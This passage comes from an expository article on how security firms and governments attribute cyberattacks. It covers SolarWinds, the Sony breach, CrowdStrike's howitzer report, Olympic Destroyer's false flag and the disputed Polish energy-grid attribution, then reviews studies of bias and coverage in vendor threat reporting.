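American intelligence may also have had some of the evidence. On 7 December, the day before FireEye's first announcement, the NSA warned that Russian state hackers were using a flaw in VMware's software to forge login credentials. The SolarWinds intruders forged credentials in a similar way. When Krebs asked whether the two were connected, the NSA gave only a general answer about what such intruders might do, and VMware said it knew of no link.

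### What comparing notes might have achieved

If a single Orion server behaves strangely, the ordinary explanation is that somebody broke into that customer's network and is misusing the software there. Brown considered this after Agency A's report. That explanation is much less plausible when the same component misbehaves in the same way at two unconnected organisations. A third case, at a think tank with a known and persistent intruder, would have made it less plausible still. By October at the latest, someone with all three reports would have had good reason to examine the update's code.

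They would probably also have found a common indicator, the domain avsvmcloud.com. The intruders used different servers for different victims, which limited the value of exchanging addresses, but the first lookup always went to that domain. The "unknown websites" in Agency A's report probably included it. Brown testified that once he saw FireEye's decompiled code in December, he needed no further analysis to connect it with both earlier cases.

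The comparison could have exposed the campaign about five months before FireEye did if it had taken place in July, or about two months before if in October. It could have cut short the theft that followed the altered updates, perhaps including the break-in at FireEye. It could not have stopped the updates themselves, because most customers who installed them had done so by the summer.

It might also have achieved nothing. SolarWinds, its customer and two outside companies had already investigated the first case together and failed to find the cause. With more reports, they would have known where to look, but somebody would still have had to spend thousands of hours reading code. FireEye was unusually well placed to do that because it owned the affected machines, had recorded what happened on them, employed the right specialists and needed to know how its own tools had been stolen. Volexity,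 by contrast, was called in to another organization's network after much of the evidence was gone. Few victims that discover an intrusion themselves, as the AI company Hugging Face did in 2026, are likely to have all of FireEye's advantages.

SolarWinds was also poorly suited to connecting such reports. It was the only organisation known to have both customers' reports, but it had an interest in not alarming either customer. According to the SEC, Agency A was still deciding whether to buy Orion at the time.

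Smith told the senators that information about attacks too often stays in silos within companies and within government. Mandia proposed a confidential channel modelled on the one American pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems without fear of punishment. He wanted companies to be able to share technical evidence without publicly admitting a breach. A company may have useful evidence on the first day but need three months to find out what it has lost, and if it fears lawsuits, it will keep quiet in the meantime. Volexity had a suspicion and a list of servers but no explanation. Such a channel would have suited it, as long as the channel accepted reports from people who could not yet say what was wrong.

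### Naming the intruders

FireEye had plenty of evidence about the intrusion but very little about who was behind it. On 8 December it said a state was responsible but did not name it. On 13 December it introduced the label UNC2452 for a cluster of activity it had not matched to any known group. Volexity, which called the same intruders Dark Halo, had found no hint of their origin in three investigations.

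This was sensible given the evidence. The intruders connected from rented servers in the victim's own country and used the victim's passwords, whereas APT1's operators had logged in from Shanghai with Chinese keyboard settings. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told the senators that the intruders had also practised "code washing", which meant removing the marks left by programming tools that analysts use to recognise an author. An investigator could follow them through a network for months and learn almost nothing about where they were based.

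Journalists were quicker to identify the group. Within days, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* cited anonymous officials who said it was APT29, also called Cozy Bear. Krebs, passing on these reports, described APT29 as a group believed to be part of Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB. The US government later linked the group to a different agency. SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails at US* noted that Russia denied the allegations.

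The US government first formally accused Russia in January 2021, calling it "likely" responsible. The Record reported that Warner called the statement an "outrageous effort to underestimate and underreport on Russian activity". He wanted a firmer statement so that the country could plan its response.

At the hearing in February, the three firms took noticeably different positions:

| Witness | Position on Russia | Reason given |
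|---|---|---|
| Smith, Microsoft | "Substantial evidence" pointed to its foreign intelligence agency, and none pointed elsewhere | Did not describe the evidence |
| Mandia, FireEye | Most consistent with Russian espionage | Behaviour fitted China, North Korea and Iran less well |
| Kurtz, CrowdStrike | Could neither confirm nor contradict it | Tools and servers matched no known group |

Mandia said he was reasoning by elimination. His firm investigated about 1,000 cases a year and had 17 years of records, and he found it odd that this intrusion matched none of them. Elimination works only if the culprit is among the suspects, and he considered four countries. Intruders who have changed their methods enough to match no earlier case are also hard to identify by those methods. Mandia's better argument was that this group kept returning to the same people and the same kinds of document, as if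 it had a list of things to collect. Such a list is harder to change than a server, because it comes from whoever wants the information. But he did not publish the comparison behind this argument, and several governments would have wanted to read American officials' email.

The US government named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as responsible on 15 April 2021, four months after FireEye's report. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, added the attribution that day in a short update and referred readers to the White House for details. Defenders had been using the alert's technical advice since December and did not need the attribution to follow it.

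In May 2022, after tracking the cluster under the provisional label UNC2452 for 17 months, Mandiant added a note to the original FireEye report that it had merged the cluster into APT29. Mandiant gave no reasons in the note and did not name a state. It made the decision more than a year after the government published its attribution.

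## Vendor attributions that were wrong, forged or disputed

Mandiant waited 17 months before matching the SolarWinds intruders to a known group. Other firms have named culprits within weeks, sometimes on evidence they would not share. Outsiders have been able to check a few of these claims against other evidence, with widely varying results.

### Norse and the Sony breach

In November 2014 hackers stole confidential data from the film studio Sony Pictures, leaked much of it and damaged thousands of computers. On 19 December the FBI blamed North Korea. KrebsOnSecurity (2014) reported that the FBI cited its analysis of the data-deleting malware, among other evidence, and said it could not disclose all its sources. North Korea had an apparent motive, because Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of the country's leader. But sceptics noted that the hackers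 had not mentioned the film at first.

Norse, a Californian security firm, soon proposed different culprits. Its senior vice president, Kurt Stammberger, told The Security Ledger (2014) that six people were directly involved, including a technically skilled employee whom Sony had laid off in May after ten years. About nine Norse researchers started from the premise that insiders were best placed to carry out such an attack. They found a list of people Sony had dismissed that spring in the leaked personnel files, identified one with the right skills, and followed her angry social media posts and her conversations with hackers. Norse said it could link someone in those conversations to a server where the earliest known version of the malware had been compiled.

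This method would probably have produced a suspect no matter who had attacked Sony. Any mass layoff is likely to include somebody who is both technical and angry, so finding such a person hardly changes the odds between an insider and North Korea. The link to the server could have changed them, but Norse would not show its evidence to Stuart McClure, who ran the security firm Cylance and visited Norse in late 2014 to discuss a joint report. He told Brian Krebs, in KrebsOnSecurity's *Sources* (2016), that Norse's founder talked for hours while dodging questions about how he had reached his conclusion. McClure kept asking to see the data, then dropped the project.

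Norse advertised a network of more than eight million "sensors", which were decoy computers that recorded attacks on themselves. They could not show what had happened inside Sony's network. Norse made a similar error in a report on Iran, where it counted half a million Iranian attacks on industrial control systems in two years. Robert M. Lee, a specialist in industrial security who had seen an earlier version, pointed out that the systems were Norse's own decoys. Norse had recorded scans from Iranian internet addresses and called them attacks by a foreign government.

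Norse briefed the FBI on 29 December, but the agents were unpersuaded, according to *FBI briefed on alternate Sony hack theory* (Dissent, 2014). CrowdStrike also supported the bureau, and its co-founder told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had independently reached the same conclusion before the FBI announced it.

A fuller account came in September 2018, when American prosecutors published a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged in Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyberattacks*, the hackers got into Sony's network by sending malware to its employees. They later used some of the same aliases and accounts against American defence contractors, at times from North Korean internet addresses. The malware in those later attacks shared a distinctive data table with the malware used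 against Sony. No court has tried Park, but this account explains the break-in without an insider and links it to other attacks that a dismissed Sony employee had no reason to carry out. Norse was almost certainly wrong, though Stammberger had admitted its findings were inconclusive.

### CrowdStrike and the howitzers

CrowdStrike made a narrower mistake two years later. In December 2016, its report *Danger Close* described a malicious version of an Android app that Ukrainian soldiers used to aim Soviet-era D-30 howitzers. This version contained X-Agent, a spying program that CrowdStrike had also found in that year's break-in at the Democratic National Committee. The firm attributed both operations to Fancy Bear, a group with ties to Russian intelligence. Its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said the app was further evidence of Russian interference in the American election.

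CrowdStrike thought the malware could have helped Russian forces locate the guns. According to the original key points, preserved in the forum post *FANCY BEAR / X-Agent compromise of Ukrainian artillery system*, Ukraine had lost over 80% of its D-30s in two years, compared with over 50% of its artillery as a whole. Even if accurate, these figures could not show that the app was responsible, because the D-30s might have been in the heaviest fighting.

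The figures were inaccurate. They were based on data from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a British think tank that publishes annual estimates of the world's armed forces. Reporters from the American broadcaster Voice of America asked the institute about them in February 2017. *Cyber Firm at Center of Russian Hacking Charges Misread Data* (Kuzmenko and Cobus, 2017) reported on 21 March that the IISS said CrowdStrike had wrongly used its data as proof of the intrusion. CrowdStrike had never contacted the institute. It also had not contacted the app's maker, Yaroslav Sherstyuk, who called the report "delusional" (Voice of America, 2017).

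Two days after VOA's story, CrowdStrike changed the loss figure to 15–20% of the pre-war D-30s. The new figure covered guns lost in combat and excluded those of a naval infantry battalion that Russia had captured whole in Crimea. The company added a dated note to its web page explaining the change.

The correction did not affect the claim that somebody had put X-Agent in the app. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, CrowdStrike said it attributed this to Fancy Bear because it had seen only that group use the program. ESET used the same kind of argument to link the password stealer CredRaptor to TeleBots. A firm that had examined the infected app could reasonably make the claim about X-Agent. To show that the malware had caused Ukraine to lose any guns, it would also have needed to know which soldiers had installed the app and how they lost their guns.

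Ukrainian army officials denied both the report and the losses, according to Novotný's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*. An army at war has reasons to deny both, so the institute's correction is better evidence. Reporters could get that correction without technical skill or access to the malware, because they knew where the number came from and could ask its source.

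### Olympic Destroyer

Norse and CrowdStrike's errors were their own, but in 2018 somebody deliberately tried to mislead analysts. On 9 February, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive worm knocked out the games' website and Wi-Fi and stopped the ski lifts at a nearby resort. Security firms called it Olympic Destroyer and quickly found similarities to the work of several groups. About two weeks later, Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* reviewed the main similarities.

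| Clue in the malware | Suspect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A file name like those used in the theft from Bangladesh's central bank | Lazarus, North Korea | Researchers had published the names |
| Wipes only the start of large files | Lazarus | Researchers had published the routine |
| Shares 18.5% of its code with a password stealer | APT3, China | Both derive from Mimikatz, a free tool |
| A routine for generating encryption keys | APT10, China | One firm had seen no other group use it |
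| Steals passwords and spreads much as NotPetya did | NotPetya's makers | The tools and techniques were public |

The program also contained unused fragments of a published version of EternalBlue, the leaked NSA tool. Talos thought these were probably bait for analysts. Microsoft's security team announced that it had found a related tool, EternalRomance, in the malware, but withdrew the claim within days. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) declined to name anyone and suggested that such a mixture of clues might be a false flag.

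Kaspersky found a much closer match in the Rich header of Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the part that destroys files. A Rich header is a small record that Microsoft's standard programming tools usually add to Windows programs. It lists the versions of the tools and the number of components each one produced, so it can help identify the computer used to build the program. Kaspersky's comparison software found that the wiper's header exactly matched one from Lazarus and matched no other file, clean or malicious, that the company knew of.

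The company has given two accounts of how its analysts reacted. In a technical article, Kaspersky wrote that the match had seemed "too good to be true" from the beginning. Its press release, *The Olympic False Flag*, describes Lazarus as the researchers' preliminary conclusion. They looked again because of what they saw at one of the affected hotels, which had given them access to a server. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* explains that Lazarus protected its programs with passwords of 30 or more characters, while this program used "123". North Korea also had little reason to disrupt a ceremony that its leader's sister was attending.

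The analysts then checked whether the header matched the program. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it had a startup routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts rebuilt almost the same program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header, because somebody had copied the original one from a Lazarus file.

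Kaspersky's researchers also found another copy of the wiper, which somebody in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning site on the day of the attack. This one had a genuine header. If its timestamp is right, the attackers compiled it almost two hours after the attack began. They had removed a 60-minute delay, apparently to get faster results, and Kaspersky thinks that in their hurry they forgot to forge the header.

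Changing a Rich header doesn't affect how a program runs, so it is an attractive place to plant a false clue. Changing Stuxnet's motor speeds, by contrast, would have changed what it did. But a forged header still has to agree with the rest of the file, and this one did not. Kaspersky published the hashes of both copies and its reading of the headers, so anyone who obtained the files could repeat the test.

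The test exposed a forgery but did not show who was responsible. Igor Soumenkov of Kaspersky told a conference that the company had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group", as quoted in Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*. This was a slight overstatement, because Kaspersky said in its main report that Lazarus might have framed itself in a double bluff, though it thought this unlikely. Kaspersky also noticed that the attackers had rented services previously used by Sofacy (Fancy Bear), but anyone with bitcoin could rent them.

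In October 2020 American prosecutors charged officers of the GRU's Unit 74455 over both the attack and NotPetya in a single indictment. The US Department of Justice alleges that two of them, Andrienko and Pliskin, developed parts of the malware used in each. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment also alleges that the attackers wrote the code to look like the work of Lazarus. Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the attack to the GRU with high confidence.

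If the prosecutors are right, the similarity to NotPetya pointed to the right group. Kaspersky had considered it and set it aside because the two programs' code differed and the techniques were public, which was still reasonable given the evidence available in 2018. Analysts had no way of knowing from the file alone that the best match was fake and one of the weakest was correct.

The Cipher Brief's *False Flags in Cyberspace* argues that forgeries like this aim less at intelligence services, which have other sources, than at public confidence in attribution. Talos pointed out that a government denying an accusation can cite a firm's honest mistake. Vitaly Kamluk, another Kaspersky researcher, told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible" and predicted many mistakes, according to The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018). That seems too pessimistic,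 since his colleagues had exposed this forgery within a month. But they benefited from a cooperative hotel and a careless attacker, which future investigators may not have.

### Two answers in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplied almost half a million people. At the farms, they damaged control equipment and cut communication with the grid operator, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, they tried to erase computers with a new wiper, but ESET's security software blocked it.

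Polish officials soon blamed Russia. On 23 January 2026, ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, the group it had earlier called TeleBots. Its analysts were still studying the code, according to Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper*. A week later, ESET explained its reasons in *DynoWiper update*. On the same day, CERT Polska, a national computer security incident team in Poland, published its own investigation and pointed to a different group, Static Tundra.

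American authorities attribute Static Tundra to the FSB, Russia's security service, whereas Sandworm is Unit 74455 of the GRU. So the two investigations both implicate Russia, but different agencies within it.

ESET started with the wiper, DynoWiper, which worked much like ZOV. ESET had found ZOV at a Ukrainian financial institution the month before and attributed it to Sandworm with high confidence. Both wipers skipped certain folders and overwrote small files completely but only parts of larger ones. As Sandworm typically does, the attackers had tried to distribute the wiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature for managing all of an organisation's computers at once. Sandworm also had a long record of attacking energy companies, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union. But ESET noted that Sandworm had usually hidden its role in Poland by spying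 quietly or disguising destruction as ransomware.

CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how the attackers worked through hijacked servers and Cisco routers. Starting from the servers, CERT Polska's analysts used commercial records of internet traffic to find more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics. These largely overlapped with a network that Cisco and the FBI had already attributed to Static Tundra. The group was known for its interest in energy companies and industrial equipment, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before.

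Three of CERT Polska's four DynoWiper samples have the same hashes as samples ESET published. Like ESET, CERT Polska saw similarities to Sandworm's older wipers, but it considered them too general for an attribution. ESET acknowledged that the script used to distribute DynoWiper shared little code with the one used for ZOV. The second wiper in the attack, LazyWiper, helped neither team. An AI language model had probably written much of it, and CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in it.

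ESET and CERT Polska had very different evidence about the attackers' infrastructure. ESET listed one internet address, which belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok and was probably hijacked, while CERT Polska listed nine, including that one. ESET said that it could not see how the attackers had got in and that its attribution covered only the wiper. It suggested that another group might have broken in first and handed the victim over to Sandworm, as the group UAC-0099 had done in Ukraine in 2025.

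Both attributions could be right if one group handed the operation over to the other, but the evidence does not fit this explanation perfectly. According to CERT Polska, the attackers used infrastructure that overlapped with Static Tundra's both to break in and to deploy the wiper. Sandworm would therefore have had to work through Static Tundra's servers or supply that group with a wiper. CERT Polska said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

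Each case also assumes that only one group uses a particular tactic or infrastructure. If Static Tundra has begun to destroy data, the lack of other known wiper groups in Europe no longer favours Sandworm. If Russian agencies share hijacked routers, the overlap in infrastructure no longer singles out Static Tundra. CERT Polska's evidence seems somewhat stronger, because the servers connect several stages of the attack, while the similarities between the wipers are fairly general. But outsiders can't easily check it, because CERT Polska published the malware but not the commercial traffic records behind its comparison.

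CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), published in August, leaves the dispute unsettled but describes an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant that supplied 50,000 people. The attackers briefly stopped a steam turbine there, though customers kept their heat and electricity. ESET had said in January that it knew of no successful disruption, so the new report corrects the public record on what the attack achieved.

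The plant's staff first blamed maintenance contractors and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks that day and suspected a connection. Investigators took more than three months to trace the intruders back from the plant, through a private mobile network connecting energy sites to the grid operator, to a router at a wind farm. The attackers had reset some equipment and wrecked the controller through which they entered the plant, and staff unintentionally erased further logs when they restored their machines. The investigators recovered records of the attackers' logins because the wind farm's router, which ran older software, kept its event log even after a factory reset.

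The new evidence strengthens the case that one group carried out the attacks at the farms and the smaller plant, because the attackers sabotaged the same type of communications device in the same way at both. But CERT Polska did not discuss in the follow-up whether that group was Static Tundra or Sandworm.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

Nobody can calculate how often these firms' attributions are wrong, which makes it harder to decide how far to trust them. There is no complete list of attributions, and no set of correct answers for all of them, or even for a random sample.

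Suppose firms publish 100 attributions, of which ten can later be checked against new evidence, and one of those ten turns out to be wrong. The error rate among the checked attributions is 10%, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 1%, if the other 90 are right, to 91%, if they are all wrong. The ten checked attributions would narrow that range only if they were typical of the rest.

The vendor attributions that have been checked by prosecutors or journalists are probably not representative of the rest. Prosecutors bring charges when they have strong evidence and their government is willing to publish some of it, so indictments may favour the easier cases. Indictments also come mostly from the United States and concern its rivals, and no comparable process has tested what firms concluded about Stuxnet. Journalists look for claims that seem doubtful. Selection by prosecutors therefore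 lowers the apparent error rate while selection by journalists raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The best evidence for an attribution usually stays secret. Talos pointed out that organisations with intercepted communications or human informants may be the least likely to share their evidence, because that could expose their sources. Even a public indictment may not be independent of the firms' work, as with APT1 and NotPetya. Many attributions appear only in private reports, where a mistake may never be discovered. Kaspersky, for example, gave its full findings on Olympic Destroyer only to police and paying subscribers.

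It is also hard to decide what counts as an error. If Static Tundra alone attacked Poland, ESET named the right state but the wrong agency. A diplomat might count that as correct, but a defender who had prepared for Sandworm's usual methods would not. Confidence levels complicate the count because some medium-confidence attributions should be expected to turn out wrong. A firm whose medium-confidence claims were always right would be too cautious. Researchers would need a long list of such claims with known outcomes to find out whether "medium" means the same thing from one report to the next.

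Counting known mistakes would also be unfair to the more open firms, because a firm that publishes only its conclusions will usually have fewer known errors than one that publishes its files and sources, even if it is wrong more often. VOA could correct CrowdStrike because the loss figures had a traceable source, and Jeffrey Carr could correct Mandiant's geography from public documents. Norse never gave outsiders the evidence for its server link, so they had to wait almost four years for prosecutors to publish a rival account. Critics raised a similar objection to the AI company Anthropic's 2025 report on Chinese state hackers, which included no indicators that others could check.

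## Statistical and interview studies of what firms report

Scholars count security firms' reports to learn which states run the most operations, whom they target and whether operations are becoming more common. These reports are often the only public source. But firms detect only some operations and publish only some of what they detect, so a count can be misleading even if every attribution is correct.

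### Reports and operations

Suppose that in one year Country A runs four operations against banks and ministries, and Country B runs six against exiled journalists. Security firms notice three of Country A's operations because the banks and ministries buy their software, but only one of Country B's because the journalists don't. Of the three Country A operations, one appears only in a private report for subscribers, another makes headlines and six firms publish reports on it, and the third gets a single report. The Country B operation that a firm noticed also gets a single report.

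| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4 | 6 |
| Operations that firms noticed | 3 | 1 |
| Operations that firms made public | 2 | 1 |
| Published reports | 7 | 1 |

Country A ran four operations and Country B ran six, but a count of reports would make Country A look seven times as active. The number of reports equals the number of operations multiplied by the share that firms notice, the share of those that they publish, and the average number of reports on each published operation. For Country A that is 4 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 3.5 = 7, and for Country B it is 6 × 1/6 × 1 × 1 = 1. A researcher would need the last three figures to calculate the number of operations from the number of reports, and nobody has them for real states.

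Trends in these counts are no more reliable. If Country A repeats its four operations the next year but only one firm writes about the dramatic one, the country's count falls from seven to two.

### A decade of public reports

Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats*, counted reports by state and target. They took 2,563 documents from three public collections covering 2014 to 2023 and had 1,509 left after removing duplicates and general surveys of trends. They used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to extract the attackers, victims and other details, and checked its output against about 120 reports that they read themselves. In that check, 88% of the victim countries the model listed were correct, and it found 86% of those the researchers had identified.

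The most frequent attackers include China, with 232 cases, Russia, with 229, and Iran, with 125. The United States is the most frequent victim, with 174 cases, followed by South Korea with 95 and India with 89. Government and defence bodies are the most common targets, at about 66 cases a year, followed by businesses at about 49.

The number of cases is closer to a count of reports than of operations. The researchers discarded texts that were very similar and treated each remaining document as a separate campaign. This method can easily count an intrusion twice if two firms wrote their own accounts of it. The researchers write that China has carried out 31 times as many attacks on the United States as the reverse. Since they found 62 cases of Chinese attacks on the United States, the ratio implies only two American attacks on China. Even if China is more active, two published cases in ten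 years are a poor measure of what American agencies did.

Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues also describe a steady decline in activity since 2021. Their yearly total of reports fell from 207 in 2020 to 74 in 2023. But the largest of their three collections shrank from 226 documents to 21 over those years. Another, maintained by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, grew from 105 in 2020 to 117 in 2022 before falling to 68. At least part of the decline therefore seems to reflect how diligently people updated the collections. The researchers acknowledge that public reports from recent years look less complete.

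Fame may also distort the counts. Roa and colleagues found that the groups with the most names also tend to have the most reports, with a correlation of 0.92. This could be because the most active groups attract the most attention, or because firms prefer to write about groups that are already famous.

Their data also show that firms' knowledge of a group can be scattered across many names. One set of four names was linked to six malware families. When the researchers added every other name that public sources treated as equivalent, they had 81 names and 321 families. Some of that increase may come from names wrongly treated as equivalent.

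### Attacks on civil society

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, examined which victims the reports leave out. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. They recorded how much attention each gave to attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities.

Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society. Civil society was the main subject of 22 reports (3.5%) and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it in passing. Only eight commercial reports traced the use of commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for monitoring phones and computers, against particular targets. Meanwhile, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found spyware servers in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

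The two kinds of source also blamed different states for attacks on civil society:

| State blamed | Commercial reports | Independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia or Iran | 35 | 6 |
| Any other state | 5 | 11 |
| Share blaming China, Russia or Iran | 88% | 35% |

The other states in the commercial reports were Vietnam, North Korea and Lebanon. The independent centres named Ethiopia and Mexico three times each, and also named Kazakhstan and four Gulf monarchies. The commercial reports covered victims in only one African country, Egypt, and in no South American country.

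Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute this pattern to who can pay. Firms publish free reports to help sell private reports and protection, and customers can't easily measure the quality of that protection. A report analyzing a sophisticated attack on a ministry advertises the firm's skill to other ministries. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who later found fast16, wrote in 2015, while at Kaspersky, that the purpose of such reports was a "PR-coup" that would attract subscribers and earn the industry's respect. From statements like this, earlier research and one formal interview, Maschmeyer and colleagues derived three factors that make a firm likely to publish: an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. Activists can rarely afford what the firms sell, and attackers can often use cheap, ordinary methods against them. The Citizen Lab estimated that one campaign against Tibetan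 activists, which no commercial report mentioned, had cost about $1,000.

The 13% figure doesn't prove neglect on its own, because nobody knows what share of all operations target civil society. The independent reports can't supply that share, because the centres that publish them choose to study civil society, as Maschmeyer and colleagues admit. Maschmeyer and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison, because one of them, Deibert, directs the Citizen Lab.

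Their case study of the Russian group APT28, or Fancy Bear, is more persuasive because it includes some evidence of whom the group attacked. The security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns belonged to civil society, and the Citizen Lab found 21% in another. If those campaigns were typical, most reports on APT28 should have had such victims to mention. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority.

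Firms might miss these victims because they have no software on activists' computers, or they might know about them and leave them out. Both would produce the same counts, but firms would need better access to victims to fix the first problem and different choices about what to publish to fix the second. One case suggests that firms sometimes leave victims out. The group Tropic Trooper attacked Tibetan activists as well as Asian governments and companies. None of the five commercial reports on it mentioned civil society, although one cited the Citizen Lab's research on the group and another, by Trend Micro, listed a domain called "tibetnews" among its indicators. Maschmeyer and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive, and they say their data cannot establish what caused the pattern.

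In the industry's defense, Zeltser told Cybersecurity Dive that a company sometimes has to concentrate on its core mission and the areas it knows, and that publicly funded bodies should fill any gap. This is reasonable and might work for hospitals or small towns. But it is a poor solution for dissidents because state security agencies are the main threat to them, as Maschmeyer and colleagues point out. They recommend more independent research funded by foundations.

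### How much one firm sees

Even the best-paying customers get a partial view. Firms sell feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators that a customer's security systems can check for automatically. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors with each other and with four large free ones, and found almost no overlap. For the 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average. The team's summary, *Commercial threat intelligence*, puts the overlap across all the feeds' data at 13% at most and concludes that vendors have "very limited coverage" of the threats they claim to track.

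Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two firms each list 1,000 indicators for a group, and 40 appear on both lists. The second firm has found 4% of the first firm's indicators, so if both lists were random samples of everything the group used, it would also have found about 4% of the total. The total would then be about 1,000 ÷ 0.04 = 25,000, and the two firms together would have missed about 23,000.

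Vendors' indicator lists aren't random samples. Two firms with customers in different countries will share fewer indicators than chance would predict, which makes the estimated total too high. Firms that copy from each other's public reports will share more, which makes it too low. The vendors may also disagree about which intrusions belong to a group. Attackers who set up separate servers for each victim, as the SolarWinds intruders often did, cause different firms to see different addresses even when they have found the same campaign. So the study is strong evidence that each vendor lacks most of the other's indicators, but weaker evidence that each vendor misses most operations.

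A second feed should therefore contain mostly new indicators, though not necessarily useful ones. Yet *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) took Bouwman and colleagues' low overlap as a sign that paid feeds would add little. It did not test any paid feeds, but found that public reports and advisories from leading vendors added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to other free sources. Low overlap would support its conclusion about paid feeds only if most of the unshared indicators were worthless. An earlier comparison of public and commercial feeds, *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), did find significant limitations in using such data for its intended purposes.

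*Kitten or Panda?* (2025) notes that a commercial feed often contains only one provider's data, so scholars can't escape the problem by buying a feed instead of reading public reports. Customers are not much better placed to judge the feeds. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid feeds and found that they chose and assessed the feeds mostly by informal rules of thumb. Much of the research on whether feeds are worth the money comes from companies that sell them, according to *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025).

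### American firms and American operations

Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021), in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents*, asked whether private attribution helps or harms the US government. They observed that American threat intelligence firms avoid openly attributing operations to their own government. Yet a tracker of state operations from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, listed 22 incidents that the United States had sponsored at least in part.

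The tracker's count of 22 for the United States could be low because the country runs few operations, hides them well, or benefits from the silence of the firms best placed to notice them. The tracker lists only operations that somebody has made public, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Maschmeyer and colleagues note that most threat intelligence firms are in North America, so their silence could remove much of the evidence. That possibility also makes the 31-to-1 ratio of Chinese to American attacks hard to interpret.

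Romanosky and Boudreaux interviewed 15 senior experts on four topics. In the conclusion of an earlier version of the study, quoted by the security policy blog Cybersecpolitics (2019), they thought that firms' skills and reach added usefully to what the government could do, and that firms and the government should cooperate more, partly through personal ties between former colleagues. But their interviewees warned that cooperation could backfire if it became too close or too structured.

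The published article also describes the risk that, as firms take over a role that only states used to have, victims, journalists and foreign governments might come to rely on them and pay less attention to the US government. Before the study, Romanosky had made related arguments in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks* (Romanosky, 2017). He wrote that firms can warn people sooner because they face fewer restrictions, such as secrecy rules, and that a government can cite a firm's findings in talks with another state without seeming aggressive. However, a firm doesn't bear the diplomatic consequences of an accusation, and a premature accusation could force a government to respond in public while it is still negotiating.

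Fifteen interviews can show which benefits and dangers insiders see, but not how often either occurs. The blog Cybersecpolitics was much harsher, objecting to metrics drawn from 15 people's opinions and dismissing qualitative research altogether. The objection to the metrics is fair, but dismissing all qualitative research goes too far, because officials and analysts know things about their dealings with each other that no collection of public reports contains. The blog also claimed that people trust Google, FireEye and CrowdStrike on attribution more than they will ever trust the US government, but offered no survey to support this.

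### Whom the public believes

No published experiment seems to have tested that claim directly by giving people the same attribution from a security firm and from a government. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) comes closest, using survey experiments to study how Americans judge claims about who carried out a cyberattack. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly, and both responded much more favourably when independent experts endorsed a claim than when the intelligence agencies did. But security firms, unlike independent experts, have something to sell. Respondents might trust CrowdStrike less if reminded that it profits from fear of hackers, or more if they had heard of its earlier investigations.

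In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios to study how certain an attribution has to be before people will act on it. In an example from Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources are 70% certain that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that Britain did in the other. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but respondents gave the benefit of the doubt more readily to allies than to rivals. If people read firms' reports in the same way, a "low confidence" label will reduce blame for an ally more than for China or Russia, the states those reports accuse most often.

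## Commercial interests and state pressure on publication

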